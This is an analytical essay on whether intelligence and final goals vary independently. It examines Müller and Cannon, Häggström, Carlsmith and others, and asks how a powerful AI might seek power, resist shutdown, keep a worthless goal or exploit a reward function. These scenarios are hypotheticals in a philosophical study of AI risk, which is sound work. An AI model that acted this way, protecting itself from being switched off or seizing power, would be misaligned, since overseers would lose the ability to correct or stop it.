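Cave finds that the word "intelligence" carries a claim to rank, which is very different from wisdom about goals. The eugenicists did not test whether anyone's aims were worth having. If anything, Cave's history shows people honouring mental ability without asking what it was for. A critic of the paperclip maximizer therefore can't use that history as evidence that intelligence includes good goals, but could use it to argue that calling mere planning skill "intelligence" does harm, because people then tend to think that whoever has the skill should be in charge. Someone who prefers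 the narrow definition could use the same history to argue for removing the prestige from the word. Cave doesn't propose giving the word up, and asks only that people notice the values it carries.

### For whom is the dispute verbal?

Chalmers points out that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on what the people arguing already agree about. He also suggests a rough test: one disagreement is part of another if settling the first, either way, would lead reasonable parties to agree about the second.

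Suppose Bostrom and a defender of the Vatican's definition agreed that great planning skill can go with a worthless goal. They would still disagree about whether to call the paperclip maximizer intelligent, because the Vatican's objection does not depend on what such a machine could do. That disagreement is verbal, although it stems from a question about what people should honour.

People who expect moral understanding to come with other kinds of understanding disagree with Bostrom about minds, so no change of vocabulary would settle their dispute. If something convinced them that a superb planner could lack moral understanding, they might well agree that a paperclip maximizer could be smart.

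Someone who says that a truly intelligent machine would have good goals "by definition", and infers that we have nothing to fear, is using a definition to support a prediction. The definition implies only that a machine with bad goals shouldn't be called intelligent, which is no reason to think that nobody will build one. He could express his fears or his confidence equally well by describing what the machine can do. To find out whether his disagreement with Bostrom is merely about words, we can ask him whether Bostrom's paperclip-making machine would stop making paperclips if it were that good at planning. If he answers that it might not, but that he still wouldn't call it intelligent, he and Bostrom expect the same behavior and disagree only about the word.

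## Does the argument for AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon believe that the standard argument for AI risk is flawed because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. Two people can use a word differently and still agree about everything that matters, but when a word changes meaning within a single argument, true premises can lead to a false conclusion. For example, feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Each premise is true on one meaning of "light", but the conclusion is false, since crows have black feathers.

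### The two premises

One premise, which Müller and Cannon call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They trace the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design even better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. People who make this claim usually picture general intelligence, something like a human mind with more of every ability.

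The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which Müller and Cannon think is true of instrumental intelligence. Chess computers, for example, differ greatly in skill although they all have the same goal. So each premise is true in a different sense of "intelligence", and the conclusion that superintelligent AI threatens humanity doesn't follow from the two together.

Someone might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so what is true of the part must matter for the whole. Müller and Cannon reply, correctly, that the thesis would then hold only for instrumental intelligence. People of any height can be illiterate, and every judge has a height, but it doesn't follow that a judge could be illiterate, because judges have to meet other requirements. Similarly, a mind with general intelligence might have another ability that rules out worthless goals. To repair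 the argument, its defenders have to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout and show that both premises are still true.

### General intelligence in both premises

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis, because a generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and might revise them. They interpret the thesis as denying "any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals".

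Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have, and an agent may be able to reflect on a goal and still keep it, just as a man who is free to leave his job may stay until he retires. To refute the thesis, one would have to show that enough general intelligence makes some goals impossible, or nearly so. Müller and Cannon show only that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. That is good evidence that a superintelligence could give up the goal of making paperclips, but the thesis is compatible with that.

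They also say that the thesis would need substantial new arguments to become credible for general intelligence. This is fair, because nobody has built a generally superintelligent machine and watched what it does with its goals. A defender of the thesis therefore needs some reason to think that such a machine could keep a worthless goal.

### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

If "intelligence" instead means instrumental intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis stands. Müller and Cannon grant that a machine could have superhuman instrumental intelligence, but they doubt that it would threaten anyone's existence. Programs already play chess and Go better than any human without endangering anyone. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like.

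The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has imagined a chess computer that does become dangerous. If it were told to maximize its performance, it would work out that it needs more computing power to play better and that it has to stay in existence to play at all. It might conclude that the safest policy is to take all the world's energy or kill everyone. Müller and Cannon point out that the computer becomes a threat only when it considers things outside the game. They describe this as moving to a wider frame, where a frame is whatever the agent treats as relevant to its problem. An adult playing chess with a small child also moves to a wider frame when she decides that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and lets the child win.

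Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general to show the difference between working within a frame and changing it. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, and his problem never changes much. The general has to keep working out what her problem is as the battle develops. She may realize she should withdraw and lose this battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think an agent needs the general's kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, and that such an agent could also reflect on its goals.

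But the general in their example never reflects on her final goal. She gives up a battle because it was only a means to winning the war, which remains her goal throughout. A general who asked whether the war was just, and went home when she decided it wasn't, would be a better example for them. As it stands, the comparison suggests that someone can be brilliant at moving between frames without ever questioning her final goal.

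### The improved Go program

Müller and Cannon make the same point with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, the program that plays Go. The successor has superhuman instrumental intelligence and the goal of winning. They say that, according to the argument for AI risk, it could think of winning by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery. It could also realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would improve them further.

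Müller and Cannon list ten more thoughts that the program supposedly could not have. Six are about particular acts. Three of these are that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that the program is responsible for what it does, and that world domination may involve suffering and the violation of rights. The other three are that, other things being equal, killing all humans has negative utility, keeping a promise is better than breaking it, and the program should avoid stabbing someone because it hurts. The remaining four thoughts are about goals in general: that some things are more important than winning at Go, that some goals are better than others, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and that more overall utility is better than less. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out so much should stop just before it sees that it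 ought to reflect on its goals, and they find this limit arbitrary.

The ten thoughts fall into more than one category. A program that planned to dominate people would have to know the fact that stabbing hurts them, and consistent goals might help it win. Only some of the thoughts, such as the one about things more important than Go, would require it to value something other than winning.

The program may also consider robbing banks and not honour simply because it is searching for ways to win, and only the first affects its chances. It could ignore honour and still be able to understand it, just as a burglar studying a house can see the paintwork but notices only the locks and the dog.

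### Two repairs

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument, and reject both. One is a form of relativism on which no goal is better than any other. Reflection could then never show that making paperclips is a mistake, so the orthogonality thesis would hold for general intelligence too. They object that nobody who warns about AI has stated or defended this assumption. They add that a relativist who spoke of "risk" could mean only that human extinction is bad by her own ethics, and could not discuss the matter with someone whose ethics favoured extinction.

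The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this account of relativism. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he writes that he is highly sceptical about moral realism, yet he argues about ethical positions almost every day. He could add that people don't need a theory of ethics to want to stay alive. The argument also doesn't need to assume relativism, because even if some goals really are better than others, a machine might not pursue the better ones.

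The other assumption is that a machine could see that its goal is wrong and still have no motivation to change. Müller and Cannon ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. Only the first question matters here, because a paperclip maximizer does have motivation, all of it directed at paperclips.

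They also say that anyone who adds this assumption no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. That is odd, because a superintelligence that knows paperclips are worthless and keeps making them would have exactly the combination of great intelligence and a worthless goal that Bostrom says is possible.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve one goal or another, so he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as something more. If understanding electricity, diplomacy or moral philosophy would help a paperclip maximizer, being good at those subjects is part of being good at making paperclips.

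A chess program that never looks beyond the board is harmless because it has only one narrow skill. A machine with the same kind of purpose and a much wider range of skills might not be. Müller and Cannon anticipate this objection and reply that widening instrumental intelligence in this way makes it general intelligence. However, they use "general" to mean both competence across many domains and the ability to reflect on final goals and perhaps revise them. A machine would need wide competence to escape human control, but they don't show that wide competence brings a tendency to revise final goals.

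Häggström then distinguishes two meanings of "accessible" in the example of the Go program. A thought may be accessible in the sense that the program can consider whether it is true, or in the sense that the program can come to accept it. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, so all ten thoughts are accessible to it in the first, weaker sense. But greater intelligence can make a thought harder to accept. A clever agent, for example, is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

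So one reason the program might not accept that killing all humans has negative utility is that the claim is false. Häggström thinks it is false from the program's point of view, since to an agent that only wants to win at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. This is the weakest part of his reply. Someone who says that killing everyone would be bad is not talking about Go, and a superintelligence would know enough English to understand that. On LessWrong, where Cannon posted the paper, an account called VCM, evidently Müller's, explained that the paper uses "utility" in Bentham's sense, which concerns pleasure and pain.

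Häggström has a better answer for that meaning. He supposes that "negative utility" means the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, or the number of times someone breaks the Ten Commandments. The program could then conclude that killing everyone has negative utility. It would still have no reason to care, because its goal is to win at Go. The table applies this answer to a few of the thoughts.

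| Thought | Could the program consider it? | Would the program accept it? | Would it then act differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Yes | Yes | Yes, it would protect its power supply |
| Stabbing the human would hurt her | Yes | Yes | Only if her pain affected the game |
| Killing all humans would reduce the world's pleasure | Yes | Yes, if it is true | Only if the program cared about pleasure |
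| Some things are more important than winning at Go | Yes | Perhaps, if there are truths about what is important | Only if knowing such a truth moved it |

### Why an agent would keep its goal

Häggström uses an argument from Bostrom to explain why a machine that can reflect on its goal might still not improve it. An agent judges any change of goal by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so it would tend to keep its current goal. Researchers call this tendency "goal integrity."

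Häggström describes an exception. He imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer, can read its goal from its code, and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximizer obeys because that leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that an agent might refuse under functional decision theory, which is controversial and was partly motivated by the hope that agents could make themselves immune to blackmail.

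In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use such cases to distinguish two versions of Bostrom's thesis. The strong version is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, whatever the agent's surroundings. The weak version is that nearly every such combination is possible in at least some surroundings. The captured machine is a counterexample only to the strong version. It does little to reduce worries about the first superintelligence, since nothing more powerful would be around to threaten it.

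Whether goal integrity follows from instrumental rationality alone is still in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that it doesn't. They say an agent is irrational about means only if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so failing to pursue it isn't irrational in this sense.

A critic in the LessWrong thread *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button, and she doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't irrational to leave it half finished. But the critic argues that she was irrational on the first day, because when she decided not to press the button, she still wanted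 the wall to be blue and knew it never would be unless she pressed it.

The critic seems right about Marian, but only because of what she wants. If someone craves ice cream, a pill that removes the craving may suit her as well as the ice cream would. A mother who wants her son to be safe would not take a pill that made her stop caring about him, even though she wouldn't mind afterwards, because it would not make him any safer. The paperclip maximizer is like the mother, because it scores possible futures by how many paperclips they contain and not by whether its desires are satisfied.

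An agent with a different scoring rule would behave differently. Suppose a machine will make 10 tonnes of paperclips this year. Next year it can either make another 10 tonnes or change its goal to making cakes and produce 30 tonnes of those.

| How the machine scores its options | Keep wanting paperclips | Switch to wanting cakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, over both years | 20 | 10 | It keeps its goal |
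| By whichever goal it has each year | 20 | 40 | It switches |
| By its present goal, this year only | 10 | 10 | It has no preference |

A participant in the *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* thread observes that an agent with the rule in the middle row would want to give itself very easy goals right away. None of these rules would lead an agent to ask whether cakes are more worth making than paperclips.

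Southan, replying in the same thread, says that the paper doesn't predict what an agent will do. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claims only that abandoning the goal isn't irrational. Most of Häggström's point still holds, since he needs to show only that a paperclip maximizer would probably keep its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals that most agents would share, concedes that if we know only the direction of an incentive and not its size, we know what an agent has some reason to do but can't yet predict what it will do.

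How the makers specify a goal also matters. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is about constructing goals that give an agent no incentive to resist updates. It also warns against the opposite problem, which it calls goal tampering. Roughly, a goal encourages tampering if the agent's best choice would change once switching goals earned it no more credit than keeping its current one. The goal in the middle row of the table encourages tampering, because without the extra 20 points the machine would have no reason to prefer cakes. If goals that avoid both problems prove workable, makers could build an agent that lets them correct it. It would accept their judgement about goals and wouldn't need any of its own.

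### Häggström's concessions

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is worthier by some more fundamental measure, and switch to that goal. Häggström answered that if it did switch, its goal would always have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximize them.

He later admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of what Lindenfors was questioning. The same reasoning could explain away any change of goal. If the machine gave up making paperclips, a defender could say that its final goal had really been something else. But some possible result has to count against a claim about what agents will do.

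Häggström also concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. A superintelligence would then stop making paperclips unless morality favoured making them, which is improbable. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends a version of this view, and its author gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true.

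Philosophers are divided on these questions. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate or give reasons. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are less likely than others to be internalists. Many internalists also hold a weaker view than Häggström's tall order requires. They claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can override these judgements.

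Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism wouldn't help. He considers a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives good advice but never feels any inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to do anything, because a sincere judgement would move her. They could say the same of a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting."

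A moral realist might refuse to call such a machine a superintelligence, but that would again be a point about what the word means. To justify predicting that nobody could build the machine, she would have to show that its other abilities depend on its making sincere moral judgements.

Häggström says we should give the tall order some probability between zero and one, which lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose someone thinks it has a 30% chance of being true, and that otherwise AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity. If there were no danger under the tall order, the overall risk would be 7%. Häggström also points out that AI might be dangerous even if the tall order is true. If morality turned out to require as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might convert our bodies into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

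### Reflecting on a goal and revising it

Müller and Cannon end by saying that they may well be wrong and that the possible loss is large enough to deserve investigation. They also expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. VCM said on LessWrong that the aim was to probe the best argument for existential risk, not to prove that there is no such risk. When a reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI think only that it *could* escape human control, VCM agreed that the paper had meant "definitely" and that the argument might be structured differently without that word.

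Several readers made a point much like Häggström's, that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. One of them went through all fourteen of the Go program's thoughts while imagining a bizarre emergency. You learn that everyone you love is in a secret prison and that the people around you are unconscious simulations. If white wins a certain game of Go, the prisoners go free, and if black wins, they suffer for ever. You would bribe black's player without hesitation. You would understand the remark that it is more honourable to win by superior play, but you would find it beside the point. The analogy isn't exact, since you want white to win only for the prisoners' sake, while winning is the Go program's final goal. But it shows that someone can be intelligent enough to have a thought and still have no interest in it.

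Another reader offered a computable version of AIXI, the theoretical agent that learns to maximize any reward, as a counterexample to the claim that broad intelligence makes goals unstable. Armstrong had similarly argued in *General purpose intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis was trivially true in the extreme theoretical case, because AIXI works equally well with any goal it is given. A third reader answered that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it can't show that an agent could reason about its goals and keep them. VCM added that the paper also makes this point.

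The answer is correct, but it implies that an agent doesn't need to reflect on its goals to be powerful, since AIXI would be extraordinarily powerful and yet can't reason about its goals. Müller and Cannon could reply that nobody can build AIXI, and that real agents have to decide what is relevant, which takes a more human kind of intelligence. So the example refutes the claim that power *must* come with reflection, but leaves open whether any powerful machine that people could build would also reflect on its goals.

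A further objection, from a LessWrong reader, is that someone can be very good at moving between frames, as the general is, without being philosophically mature. A lawyer may look at a case from twenty angles to find the one that helps her client, and a person can defend her own opinions in the same way. A superintelligence with confused values might use its intelligence to protect the confusion. The reader allowed that this might be impossible at very high levels of intelligence. It seems fairly common in people, though, since Stanovich and West found that intelligence barely affects how fairly students treat opinions they dislike.

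Looking at things from a wider frame also doesn't always lead to the same conclusion. One parent who thinks about the point of a chess game may let the child win, while another, as a reader noted, may decide that the child has to learn how hard the world is, and play to win. VCM suggested that the paper assumes only that the results of reflection would not be random. That assumption is too weak to make anyone safe, because the results would also not be random if every superintelligence that reflected on its goals concluded that humans are a nuisance. Häggström, following Armstrong's suggestion, pictures reflection as a path that ends at some stable goal. On the orthogonality thesis there are endpoints nearly everywhere, and on the tall order there is only one. There might instead be a moderate number, some good for people and some not.

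Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans change their goals. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of these changes are to instrumental goals. A man who wants chocolate, reads the label and puts it back has probably cared about his weight all along. If the woman who grew up counting sand did it to please her parents, it was never a final goal for her, so her giving it up is not evidence that people change their final goals. When a reader raised this objection, VCM replied that Müller and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to each other, and that some goals might have to stay fixed for an agent to judge anything at all.

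Häggström goes further and treats our flexibility as a symptom of confusion about what we want. His human example of single-mindedness is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin. The example weakens his case, since many addicts wish they wanted something else. People do seem to step back from some of their strongest desires and judge them, and a theory that treats this only as confusion leaves out a familiar experience. But such judgements can change very little, since an addict may reflect on his craving every morning, condemn it, and still rob his mother.

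Müller and Cannon's argument has a gap. They show that a general superintelligence would probably be able to reflect on its final goal, but it would be safe only if it were also disposed to replace a bad goal with a better one, and did so in time. One reader imagined a machine that notices Go doesn't matter only after 30 million years, when it has already destroyed all life and proved every theorem about the game.

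Dung says that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, and might be the best moral philosopher in the world, but might not *want* to change. He offers two explanations of why humans seem different. The first is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. This seems to leave out people who starve themselves for a cause. The second is that AI systems get their goals differently. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, which is a rule for scoring behaviour, and train the system to score highly. They can do this with nearly any rule, including a foolish one. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to go round in circles for ever because that collected points.

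These programs are evidence that skill and goals can vary independently in existing machines, although they only play games. Dung admits that nobody knows whether developers could use just any reward function to train a system that solves a wide range of complex problems in the real world. He also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may be so closely connected that removing the first ability would damage the second. If Railton is right, a machine trained only to make paperclips might never become clever enough to be dangerous. But he is talking about abilities rather than goals, and a paperclip maximizer could use a good understanding of what matters to people to work out what to threaten them with.

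## Does the argument work if "capability" replaces "intelligence"?

Müller and Cannon object that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Their objection would lose its force if someone could state the argument without that word. A system's capability is what it can bring about, whether or not we would call the system intelligent or wise. Several writers have tried to describe dangerous machines in roughly these terms, and some deliberately avoided the word "intelligence".

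### Other words for a powerful machine

Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly because he thought this concept was the most useful for predicting what machines would do. But knowing that a machine plans well doesn't tell us what it will plan. Bostrom suggests three ways to predict that. If competent designers built the machine, we can expect it to pursue the goal they chose. If engineers made it by copying a particular person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying could corrupt them. And if we know almost nothing about its final goal, we can still expect it to seek things that help with nearly any goal, such as resources. This last method works better for machines that plan better, because they are more likely to identify what would help.

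Knowing that a machine was wise about goals would also help us predict it, since a wise machine wouldn't turn the earth into paperclips. So Bostrom's reason supports asking about skill and goals separately, but it doesn't make goals less important. A single word for both would tell us less, because on a broad definition "not intelligent" could describe either a harmless machine with little skill or a highly skilled one with unwise goals.

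Armstrong writes in *General purpose intelligence* that even "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term. He kept "intelligence" only because it was well established. To show how much the connotations matter, he notes that "All human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible to him, but "All human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

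### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how well an agent gets what it wants. We rank every possible outcome by the agent's own preferences, then count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved. Dividing the total number of outcomes by this count shows how unlikely so good a result would be by chance. The base-two logarithm of the answer is the optimization power in bits:

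optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a control panel has ten on/off switches and therefore 1,024 possible settings. One setting sends medicine to a hospital, and another sends poison into a reservoir. A machine whose goal is to send the medicine hits a target of 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits, when it finds the right setting. A machine whose goal is to send the poison also achieves 10 bits when it finds the setting for that. If any of four settings would work equally well, the target would be 1 in 256, or 8 bits. The measure depends on how small the target is, not on whether it is worth hitting.

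Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as a number of bits, so an intelligent agent has to hit small targets in many different areas without wasting resources. One reader asked what distinguishes this from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. A rich fool can get an extraordinary house by hiring a good architect. Such cases make intelligence harder to measure, but they matter less for assessing danger, because a machine that could take over a country by paying clever people would be dangerous even if it weren't clever itself.

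Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, use "optimization power" more loosely, for the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. They replace "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer" because people feel positively about intelligence and so assume that intelligent agents have other good qualities. The word "superoptimizer" doesn't suggest modesty or honesty. They cite the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that machines might be more moral than we are, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this pattern might be explained by features of the human mind and human society that machines need not share.

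Their term "superoptimizer" also has connotations: it suggests a machine that maximizes one quantity without ever questioning the goal. Readers may therefore assume that the machine will keep its goal, just as "superintelligence" may lead them to assume that it will have a good one. "Capability" is less vivid but leaves both questions open.

### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does use the word "intelligence", but says that very little rests on it. Readers who dislike it can substitute a list of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He adds that he doesn't mean "optimization power" or anything else so broad. His argument concerns systems with three properties:

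- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is reasonably accurate about what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

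A chess program has none of these properties in full. It beats every human at chess, but winning at chess brings little power. It plans only within the game, and it doesn't model the possibility that people could switch it off. A paperclip maximizer would have all three properties, but so would a machine whose goal was to cure diseases.

Carlsmith then argues from six premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) building systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive enough to use; (4) some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous harm, say over a trillion dollars in damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently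 lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning it will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

None of these premises requires a machine with a single goal, and Carlsmith deliberately avoids assuming that an agent maximizes a utility function. He also doesn't assume that one machine takes over the world or that AI improves extremely fast. Many ordinary-looking systems with somewhat faulty objectives could together satisfy his premises.

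### The argument without the word

The following version draws on Carlsmith's premises and adds Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to show what the thesis contributes. The italicized words show what kind of claim each step makes.

1. People will be able to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that plan ahead, and that understand what power would let them do. *Empirical.*
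2. Companies or governments will want these systems enough to build and use them. *Empirical.*
3. A system could have all these abilities and still have goals that conflict with human survival or freedom. *A claim about what is possible.*
4. Some of the systems that people actually use will have such goals. *Empirical.*
5. Gaining power would help those systems to achieve their goals. *Mostly a matter of reasoning about means and ends.*
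6. Some of them will seek power, and people will fail to stop them. *Empirical.*
7. It would be a catastrophe if humanity permanently lost power to them. *A value judgement.*

If all seven steps are true, the catastrophe will happen, and even if they are only fairly probable, the risk is worth worrying about. Because "these abilities" refers to the same abilities throughout, the argument no longer has the fault that Müller and Cannon found in the original.

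Step 3 is the orthogonality thesis without the word "intelligence". The argument could do without step 3, because if some systems will have dangerous goals, as step 4 claims, then it must be possible for them to have such goals. Step 3 is useful only against someone who thinks step 4 couldn't be true. This suggests that the orthogonality thesis has received more attention than its place in the argument deserves, because most of the uncertainty is in the empirical steps.

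The goals in step 4 need not be stupid, as the example of eliminating cancer showed. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that even goals from respectable moral theories could be disastrous if a very powerful machine took them literally. A machine with the goal of minimizing human suffering might painlessly kill everyone. One with the goal of satisfying as many human desires as possible might rewire us all to want only to lie quietly on the ground, because that could be easier than satisfying the desires we have now.

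Step 7 is worth stating because some people think that a superior machine would deserve to replace us. Carlsmith worries about systems that take power from us after we have lost control of them. He doesn't claim that humans should always keep power.

### Choosing the ranking

An obvious objection to using optimization power is that the result depends on which outcomes we suppose the agent prefers. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has less than one chance in a billion of coming up. After tossing a coin 30 times, someone could say that the coin "wanted" the sequence that came up, and credit it with 30 bits of optimization power.

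Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a preference to something only if this helps us describe or predict what happens. To explain the coin's behaviour by its wishes, we would have to write out the whole sequence as the thing it wished for, so the explanation would be no shorter than the sequence itself. But if a burglar tries each door in a street until one opens, we can predict what he will do at the next door by supposing that he wants to get into a house.

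The result also depends on what we think would have happened anyway. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) notes that tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who makes no special effort has a 1 in 4 chance of getting a taco in Berkeley and a 1 in 1,024 chance in the desert. Getting one would take 2 bits of optimisation in Berkeley and 10 in the desert. A woman who always gets her taco would look far more powerful after moving to the desert, though her abilities and tastes hadn't changed.

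A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. An agent that gets the second best of three outcomes receives the same score whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers ways to account for these differences, finds fault with them all, and leaves the question open. One gives an agent twice as many bits if we double all the numbers that represent its preferences, although this wouldn't change any of its choices. Another depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome can't happen.

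These problems are serious for anyone who wants a universal scale of capability, but the argument for AI risk doesn't need one. We can find out whether a machine is better than the best human campaigners at persuading voters without calculating its optimization power or knowing its goals. The taco example does show that capability depends partly on circumstances, which matters for step 6 because people may be able to make a machine less capable of harm by restricting its access to money, computers and other people.

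### Would wide capability improve a machine's goals?

Müller and Cannon could predict, without using the word "intelligence", that broadly capable systems would tend to give up worthless final goals. If that prediction is right, step 4 is less likely to be true.

Armstrong's sentence about superefficient algorithms isn't a strong argument against the prediction, though it makes the prediction sound silly. The same machine could be called an "algorithm", which suggests something mindless, or a "rational being", which suggests someone thoughtful. If our reaction changes with the description, we shouldn't put much trust in either reaction.

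Armstrong has a better argument, about the people who build the machines. A dictator who wanted a machine to keep him in power, and had heard that very capable machines become kind, would do everything he could to prevent that in his own, perhaps with help from weaker machines that already served him. If every very capable machine ended up with the same good goals, all such attempts would have to fail, however determined and well informed the builders were. Armstrong reasonably finds this very unlikely.

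The argument is less effective against the more modest claim that capable machines would *usually* improve their goals if nobody tried to stop them. Armstrong asks why we should expect machines' goals to become more alike if they end up with goals their makers didn't intend. Accidents and faulty designs might make their goals more varied instead, so a machine that started with a good goal might revise it into a bad one.

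As Muehlhauser and Helm say, we can't predict from a machine's optimization power that it will ever decide it has made enough paperclips. But we can't predict that it won't, either. Bostrom thinks people often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. A machine with many vague goals might do the same, however good it was at research and engineering.

There is a little experimental evidence that greater capability can make a mismatch in goals worse. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a study of agents trained with rewards that didn't quite match what the researchers wanted. The more capable agents departed further from the intended goal, sometimes very suddenly. But these agents were far simpler than the machines Müller and Cannon have in mind, and presumably couldn't think about their goals at all.

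### From possible to likely

Someone could accept that every step of the argument might be true and still think the catastrophe is very unlikely. Each of Carlsmith's six premises assumes that the earlier ones are true, so we can multiply their probabilities. If someone gives each premise a 60% chance, she thinks each is more likely than not, but the chance that all six are true is only about 5%. If she gives each an 80% chance, the result is about 26%. These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the conclusion depends on modest differences of opinion about the steps.

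Carlsmith first put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls his estimate subjective and highly unstable. He also warns against relying too much on a comparison that people often use to make the danger seem obvious, in which humans control what happens to chimpanzees, supposedly because we are cleverer. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much about how they build AI.

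Hadshar reviewed the evidence for some of these steps in 2023 and found it "concerning but inconclusive". She found strong evidence that AI systems sometimes learn goals their designers didn't intend. For example, developers trained a healthcare system to predict how much patients' care would cost, as a measure of how sick they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients, the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. This harmed patients, but the system was not trying to gain power. Hadshar found no public example of an AI system with unintended goals seeking power, and several researchers she interviewed said that evidence from existing systems was only a small part of why they were worried.

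In 2023, then, the case for step 6 rested mostly on reasoning about what future systems would do. Systems have since become much more capable, and developers now have to decide how to handle a model that could cause serious harm before they know whether it ever would.

### Safety thresholds

OpenAI bases its safety thresholds on what a model can do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. Astra was the first model the company placed at this level.

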